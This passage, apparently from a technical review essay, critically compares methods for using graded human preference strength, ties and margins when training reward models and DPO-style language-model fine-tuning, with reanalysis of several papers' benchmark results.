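The derivative simplifies to 1 − σ(a − s) − σ(b − s), which is zero when the gap is halfway between the thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0.3, 1.2 and 2.5, with matching negative ones for reverse preferences. A gap between −0.3 and 0.3 is then a tie, and a gap between 0.3 and 1.2 is a slight preference. If a pair graded as a slight preference has a gap of 1, the gap is above the interval's midpoint, so the derivative is +0.12 and training narrows the gap. If the same pair were graded "much better", which has no upper threshold, the derivative would be −0.82 and training would widen the gap.

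They also tried an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a separate penalty for each threshold:

all-threshold loss = −Σ log σ(±(s − threshold)),

with a plus sign for thresholds below the annotator's grade and a minus sign for those above it. A gap that is three grades out therefore costs more than a gap that is one grade out. (The formula as printed in the paper gives "slightly better" the same loss as a tie, which looks like an indexing slip. If the code has the same slip, the results for this loss understate it.)

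The table compares the derivatives at a gap of 1:

| Loss | Slightly better | Better | Much better | Gap at which a slight preference stops pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 | None |
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.73 | −0.88 | None |
| Weights of 1, 2 and 3 | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.81 | None |
| Soft labels of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.22 | 1.10 |
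| Ordinal likelihood | +0.12 | −0.37 | −0.82 | 0.75 |
| All-threshold | −0.04 | −1.04 | −2.04 | 1.05 |

For a slight preference, only the ordinal likelihood clearly pushes a reward gap of 1 back down. At a gap of 2, soft labels and the all-threshold loss also push it down, but the soft-label push is weak, at 0.13 compared with 0.54 for the ordinal likelihood. The soft-label push cannot exceed 0.25, however large the gap becomes.

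An ordinal loss can also learn from ties, which pull the gap s toward zero. In 1967, Rao and Kupper added a tie parameter λ to the Bradley–Terry model. The first answer wins with probability σ(s − log λ), the second wins with probability σ(−s − log λ), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. This is the ordinal model with two thresholds, at log λ and −log λ. In Davidson's 1970 model, a tie is ν·e^(−s/2) times as likely as a win for the first answer, where ν controls how common ties are.

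*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* objects that λ is one more number to tune, that five grades would need several such numbers, and that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. Estimating the thresholds from the data avoids the tuning but creates a problem of scale.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If a slight preference has a reward gap of 0.75, in the middle of its interval, the model gives the correct grade a probability of only 0.22. Multiplying every reward and threshold by 10 raises that probability to 0.98 without changing how the model ranks the answers. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair falls in its correct interval, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together always reduces the loss, so training has no finite end point.

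Their remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. The penalty kept both the thresholds and the rewards bounded, whereas without it the thresholds grew throughout training. Plain Bradley–Terry has the same weakness, because once the model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all the rewards lowers the loss. Developers don't usually add a penalty to prevent this.

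The researchers also tested whether to make the thresholds symmetric, so that the interval for "A slightly better" mirrors the one for "B slightly better". They prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if annotators are equally strict in both directions. The symmetric version had the higher average in 10 of 12 comparisons, and its mean advantage across all 12 was 3.5 percentage points. They take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. But the asymmetric version adds only three parameters to models with seven or eight billion, and three parameters seem unlikely to cause that much overfitting. Unstable training or luck may account for part of the difference.

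### Ratings against preferences

A developer can also train the model to predict each answer's rating directly, without using pairs. The loss is the squared error, (r − g)², where r is the model's score and g is the rating from 0 to 4. This treats the grades as equally spaced numbers, but it gives the scores an absolute meaning. An answer that scores 3 is mostly helpful, so a developer can filter out everything below 3. Bradley–Terry scores have no such absolute meaning, and for one of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' models they ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

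Because HelpSteer2 has both ratings and preferences for the same answers, the team could compare the methods fairly. They trained Llama 3.1 70B in each way and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The score is the average accuracy over four categories:

| Loss | Trained from the original language model | Trained from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
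| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored 1.2 points higher than the plain loss in the first column and 1.0 higher in the second. Both losses used the same pairs, so the comparison isolates whether knowing the strength of a preference helps beyond knowing its direction. The margin loss matched the plain loss in the first column and scored 0.3 points higher in the second.

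Sampling error on a benchmark of this size is roughly half a point per score, and the paper gives one score per method, with no measure of variation between runs. The improvement is also uneven. When training started from the original language model, the scaled loss did better on hard chat questions (83.5 against 80.3) and safety (93.2 against 90.5), but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9). NVIDIA researchers Wang, Zeng and colleagues nevertheless used the scaled loss again for HelpSteer3.

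Reward models trained on ratings alone and preferences alone scored about the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. Combining the two worked better. The scaled model that started from the helpfulness model scored 93.7, and 94.1 after a further step that extrapolated the change in its weights. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the annotation format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

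Regression on several attributes still ignores how those attributes affect one another. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026) point out in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* that a rater may call an accurate answer unhelpful because it is long-winded. They model all the ratings jointly, with a parameter for each pair of attributes, and show that Davidson's tie model is the special case of independent, two-level ratings. Joint modeling improved their predictions of comparisons on film ratings, but they haven't shown that it makes a better reward model.

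### How well do learned thresholds work?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama, Mistral and Zephyr, on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested each on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. That makes 12 settings. Averaging the accuracies from their tables gives:

| Loss | Average over 12 settings | Settings in which it was best |
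|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric thresholds | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric ordinal loss was best in four of the six RM-Bench settings and three of the six RewardBench settings. Its clearest win was with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, where it scored 84.3% on RewardBench and the best of the three hand-tuned losses scored 80.2%. Its clearest defeat was with Zephyr on the same data, where soft labels scored 80.7% and the ordinal loss tied for last at 76.8%. Its average lead over the best hand-tuned loss in each setting is only 0.2 points. This comparison is demanding, since nobody knows in advance which hand-tuned loss will win, but the lead is well below the "2-5% on average" that the paper reports.

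All of these results come from a single random seed, but the paper's experiment with noisy labels gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance. When the researchers trained the symmetric model on deliberately corrupted labels, its RewardBench average ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with clean labels. They describe such variations as "not meaningfully different from the baseline". By that standard, only the win with Llama on HelpSteer2 is larger than the noise.

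The noise experiment raises another doubt. In the most extreme version, the researchers moved every label one grade up or down at random, so that each "slightly better" became either "better" or a tie. The model trained on these labels scored 84.6%, slightly higher than the one trained on the original grades. The researchers' explanation is that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias, but random shifts up and down aren't systematic. A simpler explanation is that the benchmark mostly tests whether the model picks the better response, and the shifts rarely changed which response was labeled better.

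The main tables leave out plain Bradley–Terry, so they can't show what the grades add to two-way labels. Only one separate analysis includes it, using Llama trained on HelpSteer2. Plain Bradley–Terry made 433 errors on RewardBench, and the symmetric ordinal model made 282, which is 35% fewer.

That would be an impressive gain, but the error count is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Getting 282 of 2,985 wrong means an accuracy of 90.6%, but the category scores in the main table imply at least 390 errors for the same configuration, even allowing for the categories' different sizes. The analysis may have used a different checkpoint. Ties also complicate the comparison, because the ordinal model's 8,677 training pairs include them and a plain Bradley–Terry model can't learn a preference from them. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra pairs instead of the grades of strength.

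#### Were the remaining errors really smaller?

The paper claims that the ordinal model's errors were 87% less severe than those of plain Bradley–Terry. Severity here is how far the rejected answer's reward exceeded the chosen one's, averaged over the pairs that a model ranked wrongly. The average was 3.827 for plain Bradley–Terry and 0.501 for the ordinal model.

These gaps are in raw reward units. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, but the plain model has no comparable penalty. Dividing all of a model's rewards by 10 would shrink its errors by 90% without changing its rankings.

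The difference between the reported figures looks largely like a difference in the scale of the models' scores. The largest errors were about 20 for the plain model and about 2.5 for the ordinal model, and in both models the largest error was about five times the average. A fair comparison would divide each error by the model's typical gap on the pairs it ranked correctly, or compare the probabilities the models assigned. Without such a comparison, the 87% figure doesn't show that the ordinal model is less confident when it is wrong.

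#### Predicting the grade itself

Ranking benchmarks don't measure whether the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is the right size. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by checking how often the gap fell in the interval for the annotators' grade. The symmetric model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%.

For comparison, the researchers froze models trained with the other losses and then fitted thresholds to them. The best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%, so the paper concludes that thresholds and rewards have to be learned together.

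But a rule that always predicts a tie would do better than those frozen models. About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs are ties and another 33% are slight preferences, so the rule would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. Well-fitted thresholds shouldn't do worse than that, which suggests that something went wrong in fitting them. Perhaps the frozen models had much larger gaps on their training pairs than on new ones. The ordinal model beats the rule by about 8 percentage points for exact grades and 17 within one grade, so it has learned something about preference strength. But the ordinal loss's advantage over other losses is probably smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

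### What the theory assumes about annotators

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives a different argument for grades, which doesn't need thresholds. It codes each grade as a number between 0 and 1 and uses that number as a soft label. Its one assumption, called marginal unbiasedness, is that these numbers average to the share of people who prefer the first answer.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A. With two options, annotators pick A 80% of the time and the labels average 0.8. With a tie option coded 0.5, they might say "A" 60% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time, which also averages 0.8. The variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06. With two more options coded 0.25 and 0.75, they could say "A slightly better" 80% of the time and "A better" 20% of the time, and the variance would fall to 0.01.

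The model would learn the same thing from all three sets of labels if it had unlimited data, but noise can mislead it when data is limited, and finer labels contain less noise. The paper uses this idea to prove that finer feedback gives a tighter bound on how far a model's performance on new data can fall short of its performance in training. The proof randomly converts fine labels into coarse ones, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether a tie becomes a win for A or B.

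Developers who cut grades use a fixed threshold rather than drawing each label at random. If every annotator calls A "slightly better", coded 0.75, the cut turns every label into 1. Training on the soft labels would stop widening the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B at 1.10, whereas training on the cut labels keeps widening it. Cutting therefore adds a bias that the theorem doesn't cover, so the theorem probably understates what a developer loses.

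The assumption about annotators is harder to defend. It requires "slightly better" to mean that about 75% of people would prefer that answer, and the paper suggests writing this into the guidelines. But if one answer contains a small but undeniable error, an annotator could reasonably call the other slightly better while being sure that nearly everyone would prefer it.

The paper's experiments don't test this, because no human graded anything. A large reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels from it that satisfy the assumption by construction. They then trained two small models, with five runs for each kind of label. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench:

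| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a tie option. The gains were much smaller on new pairs from the same source as the training data, where five levels improved on two by at most 0.4 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied how many were ties. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised both models' accuracy by about 1 point on pairs from the same source as the training data. On RewardBench, the same change raised Gemma's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and left Llama's at about 77%, while larger shares of ties had mixed effects. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer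 the same score.

Ties did greatly reduce overconfidence. Gemma's average loss, measured against the large reward model's probabilities, was 6.48 with no ties and 0.60 when ties made up a quarter of the pairs. A developer who drops ties loses this check on the size of the gaps. According to the same paper, Meta went further for Llama 3, merging "significantly better" with "better" and discarding all the weaker preferences.

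### When strength is only noise

In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) study a simple method that ranks items by adding up their grades. They prove that, given enough comparisons, the method makes fewer errors if the analyst first reduces every grade to a win or a loss.

The result depends on the assumption that the true gap between two items affects which one a person prefers but not how strongly. Someone who has picked a winner is then as likely to say "much better" for a close pair as for a lopsided one. Strength therefore carries no information about the gap, and including it can only add noise. If one item wins 75% of the time and strengths of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, summing the grades takes about 22% more comparisons than counting wins to give an equally clear signal.

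HelpSteer2 doesn't fit that model. In 93.4% of its strong preferences, the same annotators' helpfulness ratings for the two responses differed by 3 or 4 points, while slight preferences most often went with a difference of 1. The proof is still useful as an estimate of the risk. A scaled loss relies on the grades much as a sum does, so a developer whose annotators use "much better" haphazardly would lose some efficiency. An ordinal likelihood is better protected in principle, because it can learn thresholds that make the grades less informative.

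### Scores with probabilities

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the grades are in the model's output. The reward model gives each answer a probability for every score from 1 to 9, which it reads off the language model's own probabilities for those digits. The chance that the chosen answer is better is then

P(chosen wins) = Σ P(chosen scores i) × P(rejected scores below i).

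For example, if the chosen answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the rejected answer is equally likely to be a 6 or a 4, the chosen answer scores higher with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. A wide spread of scores can represent an answer that people disagree about, as in Zhang and colleagues' model of diverging preferences.

Training needs only chosen and rejected labels, so annotators don't have to grade anything. Replacing this loss with plain Bradley–Terry in the same 32-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%. The gain over Bradley–Terry comes from a better output format.

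The researchers then added real grades by labeling each answer good, normal or bad, and trained the model to score good answers from 7 to 9, normal ones from 4 to 6 and bad ones from 1 to 3. On general benchmarks, where an AI had supplied most of the labels, this changed the overall average by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. On role-play answers with more careful manual labels, it raised the average from 68.1% to 70.2%, compared with 66.3% for plain Bradley–Terry. Three of the four measures in that average check whether the top answer is good or the bottom one bad, so they favor a model trained on exactly those labels. These measures are also useful to developers, because the best of several bad answers may not be worth showing.

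### Comparing comparisons

Annotators may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to put either on a scale. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use such judgments to set margins. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the loss is

−log σ(s_AB − s_CD).

The method uses the gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one, so nobody has to set the margin by hand. It holds the weaker gap fixed during each training step, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Like ResponseRank, it uses only the order of the strengths, but it can compare pairs from different annotators and prompts.

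The formula applies to a reward model, but the researchers tested it only in DPO, where the trained language model's probabilities imply a reward for each answer. Their labels came from differences in UltraFeedback's AI-generated scores, or from GPT-4.1, whose labels matched the order of those differences 75.4% of the time.

One version raised the accuracy of the implied rewards on UltraFeedback from 71% to 80%, but replacing the strength labels with random ones raised it slightly further. The researchers acknowledge that the gain may come from how they sampled the pairs, which gave weak preferences more weight. With GPT-4.1's labels, RewardBench scores were nearly the same for every method, from 73.1% with no margin to 73.8% with margins taken from the scores. These results don't show that strength information helps the method rank answers, and they don't measure the method's effect on what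 the language model writes.

### Which gains over two-way labels are established?

Using the strength of human grades probably improves a reward model's ranking slightly, but a large gain is unproven. The best evidence is Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' comparison, in which weighting pairs by strength improved RewardBench accuracy by about 1 point. It used the same pairs for both losses and found a similar gain from two starting points, but with one dataset and no repeated runs. Afsharrad and colleagues' 35% reduction in errors is much larger but much less certain. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their training 30 times and got 0.6 points from stated strength, which could be chance.

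The gains of 3 to 4 points from finer labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* are better replicated, but they come from grades that follow the theory exactly. Because human annotators' grades don't, these gains are an optimistic upper range for what human grades would produce.

No loss has proved best for using the grades. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that the scaled loss clearly beat the margin loss, but the two were almost level across Afsharrad and colleagues' 12 settings. A developer who only wants better rankings could start with the scaled loss, which takes one extra multiplication. The ordinal likelihood makes more sense for a developer who also wants to keep ties or predict how strong a preference will be, where it does better than guessing. To find out how much of the ordinal likelihood's benefit comes from the grades, researchers would need to train with it and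 with plain Bradley–Terry on the same untied pairs, using several random seeds, and then add the ties back.

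## Does keeping preference strength produce a better-trained model?

Better rankings from a reward model matter only if they lead to a better language model. Training changes a model's answers to many prompts, and usually some improve while others get worse. If an update improves the answers to 60% of prompts by 0.2 points each and worsens the other 40% by 2 points each, the new model wins 60% of comparisons with the old one, but its answers are 0.68 points worse on average (0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 2).

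Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can reliably settle such trade-offs between prompts if its only data is which answer is better. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another about the second, but both would label every pair of answers identically. The method would therefore select the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't change this.

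They call plain choices "ordinal" data and argue for "cardinal" data, in which an improvement of 5 is worth as much as five improvements of 1. Grades fall in between, because the steps from one grade to the next may be uneven.

The trade-offs occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs through a DPO run, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with.

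### Can choices alone reveal strength?

The proof assumes that every label is certain. Under a Bradley–Terry model, labels are partly random, and they carry information about preference strength because people choose the better answer more often when the reward gap is larger. With enough repeated comparisons of the same two answers, a developer could work out the gap without asking anyone for a grade.

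Large preference gaps take many repeated votes to measure. Distinguishing a gap of 3 from a gap of 4 takes roughly 300 votes on a single pair, because people pick the better answer nearly every time in both cases. The measurement also requires a correct model of the noise in people's votes. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

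Preference datasets contain few repeated comparisons. Khorasani and colleagues audited the training pairs that remain after removing ties and found that 6,764 of 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 had only one pair of answers, as did nearly all prompts in HelpSteer3. A model trained on the combined labels therefore has to infer how much better one answer is than the other by pooling data across prompts, treating similar pairs as repeats of the same comparison.

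Pooling annotators' choices can confuse preference strength with noise. The probability of choosing one answer over another depends on the gap in quality divided by the amount of noise, so doubling both leaves the probability unchanged. If annotators split 60 to 40, the two answers may be close in quality, or one may be clearly better but the prompt so confusing that many annotators choose the worse one.

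Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to infer strength from choices anyway. Ordinary DPO multiplies the difference between two log-probability ratios, Δ, by a fixed constant β. Their method draws β from a learned distribution and averages over it:

loss = −log E[σ(βΔ)].

They report an overall gain of 11.2 points over DPO with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. But every pair uses the same distribution, so the loss still depends only on Δ, and the method can't mark one pair as a strong preference and another as a slight one. Khorasani and colleagues reproduced one version of the method on HelpSteer3, where it won 49.4% of comparisons against DPO with a 1-billion-parameter model and 48.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. They used different data and models, so their result doesn't refute the original, but the gain evidently doesn't hold in every setting.

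### What choices can cost in the worst case

Disagreement between users makes the problem worse. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the model a method produces. They assume that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and prefers one answer to another with probability σ(β × the difference in value).

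Suppose β is 5 and one user in five values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the rest value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The minority picks A 99% of the time, but the majority picks B only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. Overall, A wins 50% of comparisons, which looks like a tie, although A has an average value of 0.20 and B only 0.08.

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

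(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. In the worst case, then, a developer gets only about 40% of the achievable average utility, however many users take part. If a single user compared the same answers many times, the choice frequencies would reveal that user's utilities and this loss would disappear.

Part of the damage comes from the training method rather than the labels. With DPO and standard reward-model training, distortion can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice. Nash learning from human feedback trains toward a model that no other permitted model would beat more than half the time, and its distortion matches the bound above. A developer could therefore avoid some of the worst cases without collecting preference strengths.

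Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a related limit that doesn't depend on disagreement. They assume that a language model already has m strategies, that training only decides which strategy it uses on which prompts, and that the model can't tell prompts apart well enough to pick the ideal strategy every time. Under these assumptions, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, any training method has some goal on which the best available model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m.

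The method is likely to miss a strategy that loses most comparisons narrowly but wins a few by a lot. One example is backtracking, in which a model rechecks and corrects its own reasoning, which clutters answers to easy problems but is essential for hard ones. In a test on 50 reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, Gemini 2.0 Pro stood in for an annotator and preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Human annotators might be more patient, and the test covers only the narrow losses because both answers were always correct.

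These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how often developers meet them. They also suggest remedies that take little extra work. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the shortfall within a constant factor, using a number of numerical judgments that grows only in proportion to log² m. Annotators could also call a tie unless one answer is significantly better. That makes the labels coarser, but in the opening example it would turn the slight gains into ties and leave the serious losses as the only preferences. It works only when a coarse idea of success is good enough.

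### Good-or-bad labels on single answers

KTO trains on individual answers marked desirable or undesirable, and those labels can also reveal some of these losses. If a 2-point drop turns good answers into bad ones and a 0.2-point gain rarely changes a label, the updated model in the opening example will produce fewer desirable answers than the old one. Chosen and rejected labels would show only that the updated model wins 60% of the time. Good-or-bad labels can therefore preserve some information about preference strength that comparisons lose, provided that the cut-off falls between the old quality and the new.

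KTO is practical because it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt. A developer with one rated answer to each of 10,000 prompts can use all of them for KTO but none for DPO. KTO can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which rate one answer at a time. Whether the extra data make up for the missing detail depends on their quality, and people who click a thumb haven't had an annotator's training or guidelines.

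### How DPO can use strength

DPO can use most of the losses designed for reward models, because it has its own version of the gap s, a constant times the difference between the two answers' log-probability ratios. Khorasani and colleagues set the constant to 0.05 and tested several ways of including the strength k, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

| Method | Loss | What strength changes |
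|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(s) | Nothing |
| Fixed margin | −log σ(s − k) | The gap needed for a low loss |
| Offset (ODPO) | −log σ(s − 0.75k) | The same, with a smaller margin |
| Soft target (MMPO) | Cross-entropy with target σ(2.2k) | The probability that the model should match |
| Margin with prompt scale | −log σ((s − k)/q) | The gap needed, with a sensitivity q for each prompt |

In the fixed margin method, the rule is fixed, but the margin grows with preference strength. The soft targets are 0.90, 0.988 and 0.999, which are close to ordinary chosen and rejected labels. They use a slope of 2.2, which was the largest of the four the researchers tried and did best in tuning. A smaller slope would have made slight preferences look much less certain.

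The prompt scale q accounts for noisier preferences on some prompts. When a pair is exactly at its margin, doubling q halves how strongly training changes the gap. One comparison can't determine both a gap and a scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins determine the scale only if giving each answer its own offset can't reproduce them. Excluding pairs that compare an answer with itself, no HelpSteer2 prompts and only 12 HelpSteer3 prompts meet that condition.

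They therefore estimate q from features of the prompt. They train five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure the gaps on the remaining fifth. A small network then learns which prompts tend to have gaps above or below their margins and assigns each prompt a scale between 0.5 and 2. The researchers don't claim that q measures annotators' uncertainty, because it could also reflect the auxiliary models' mistakes.

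Their full method also divides each answer's log ratio by its length. Without this step, a margin of 3 requires a difference of 60 between the two log ratios (3/0.05), which is easier to reach with a long answer than with a short one.

### Do strength margins improve the model?

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. Each run used 150 updates of 128 pairs, or about half the data. A separate reward model, Skywork, then scored each model's answers against those of a model trained with plain DPO. These are the results on 800 prompts, with 95% intervals for the larger model:

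| Method | Uses strength | Win rate, 1B | Win rate, 8B | Mean score difference, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% (51.4 to 58.2) | +0.32 |
| ODPO | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% (49.4 to 56.2) | +0.07 |
| MMPO | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% (42.4 to 49.2) | −0.69 |
| γ-PO | No | 54.6% | 49.8% (46.4 to 53.2) | +0.10 |
| SimPO | No | 51.2% | 58.9% (55.6 to 62.4) | +1.23 |
| Full method, with q fixed at 1 | Yes | | 56.6% (53.1 to 60.0) | +0.53 |
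| Full method | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% (62.0 to 68.6) | +1.80 |

The full method clearly beat DPO under this judge, and its 8B answers were slightly shorter than DPO's, so the judge wasn't just rewarding length. But preference strength is only one part of the method. For the 8B model, 4.8 points of the lead over DPO come from the fixed margin, 1.8 from adding length normalization, and the remaining 8.7 from learning the prompt scale. In a direct comparison, the version with learned scales beat the one with q fixed at 1 in 57.7% of cases.

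This breakdown doesn't fully separate the effect of preference strength from the effects of the method's other parts. The researchers used the strengths to fit the prompt scales, so some of the 8.7 points may depend on strength, and they didn't test the full method without it. SimPO, which normalizes for length and gives every pair the same margin, did slightly better than the version with q fixed at 1, but it also differs by not using a reference model.

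Even the 4.8 points for the fixed margin may not come from preference strength. Plain DPO has no margin, while the fixed-margin method adds one averaging about 2. Giving every pair a margin of 2, or shuffling the strengths among the pairs, would show whether the differences in strength matter or only having a margin does. Shuffling is worth trying because random strengths did as well as real ones in one of the experiments on reward accuracy by Chittepu and colleagues.

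The fixed margin's gain also looks fragile. It nearly disappeared with the 1B model, and the 8B fixed-margin model scored slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval (15.7% against 16.4%). That benchmark has 805 general instructions, and GPT-4.1 was the judge. The full method scored 21.6% there, and 17.8% with q fixed at 1. On HelpSteer2, with a 1B model and 224 prompts, the fixed margin had a 52.2% win rate against DPO (interval 45.8 to 58.7), compared with 63.0% for SimPO and 64.7% for the full method.

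The win rate also reduces graded scores to wins and losses, since any difference in Skywork's score above one millionth counts as a win. If strength labels helped a model avoid serious failures, the benefit should appear more clearly in the average score than in the win rate. But the 8B fixed-margin model had a win rate significantly above 50%, while the interval for its mean score difference included zero, running from −0.17 to +0.82.

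All the main results come from one training run per method, so the intervals account for variation across test prompts but not across training runs. The researchers trained three earlier versions of the method with two random seeds each, and each version's win rates were within a point of each other. That is reassuring, but γ-PO, which uses no strength labels, beat DPO only with the small model, while the fixed margin beat it only with the large one. It's hard to know whether such patterns mean anything without more runs. The results also depend on Skywork as the judge, and its scores could reflect the same preferences as the training data without matching what users value.

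### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected a different kind of strength label by asking five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another. They gathered more than 25,000 judgments. The annotators said the question made each comparison only about 6% to 10% slower. One pair of answers to a question about data structures received a value of 6.34 because the worse answer was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair of adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family" received 0.13.

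Their version of DPO, called CDPO, minimizes (s − w)², where w is the stated value. CDPO would always find the best available model if every possible pair had an accurate value and money were worth the same to a person whatever the improvement. To combine annotators, the researchers divide each person's values by their standard deviation. This further assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, so it removes any real difference in how much people care.

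In the first experiment, annotators judged three prompts on which two hypothetical models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers fed only the prompt-level judgments to each method:

| | CDPO picked the preferred model | DPO picked the preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 cases | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| The 48 cases where the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

This result is good evidence that preference strength contains information about which model a person wants. That information is often unnecessary, though, since the methods agreed in 88% of cases. The same annotators supplied both the values and the overall preferences, so the result doesn't show that one person's stated strengths predict another person's choice of model.

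The second experiment used a reward model instead of human annotators. DPO was trained only on which response scored higher, while CDPO was also trained on the exact difference in reward. The CDPO model scored 50% higher on reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model did after 14,000. This is close to a best case for CDPO, because real annotators can't give exact differences and the same reward model provided both the labels and the final scores.

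With the human values, the benefit was much smaller:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO picked the preferred response about as often as DPO overall. As the theory predicts, it did better where annotators cared more and worse on style. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the paper describes the gain as winning 55% more battles, but this is a rise of only 2.1 percentage points. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures.

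CDPO also replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, so any difference between the two models could come from the loss rather than from preference strength. Training with the squared loss and the same value for every pair would separate the two effects. The paper also reports that CDPO's implied rewards predicted held-out values with 56% less squared error than DPO's, but this comparison has a similar weakness, because CDPO is trained to minimize that error and DPO's training doesn't tie its rewards to the scale of the annotators' values.

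### Margins without human strength labels

Adjusting margins can help even without human strength labels. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) introduces γ-PO, which sets each pair's margin during training from the model's own reward gaps. Adding γ-PO to DPO raised an 8B Llama model's average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from 40.7 to 42.0, and adding it to SimPO raised the average from 44.1 to 47.1. A test of human strength labels should therefore include a method like this, as Khorasani and colleagues did, and not only plain DPO.

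Chittepu and colleagues, who infer margins by comparing preferences with one another, found that a model that gets better at ranking answers doesn't necessarily write better ones. One of their two sampling methods made the model better at telling good answers from bad in familiar data, but lowered the quality of its own answers. Models trained with the other method wrote better answers than models trained using DPO with fixed margins or margins taken from scores.

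Preference strength can also determine how to train on a pair, instead of setting a margin. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings, then trained an 8B Llama model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Pairs with larger gaps produced better models. When the two answers are similar, DPO can make the chosen answer less likely along with the rejected one.

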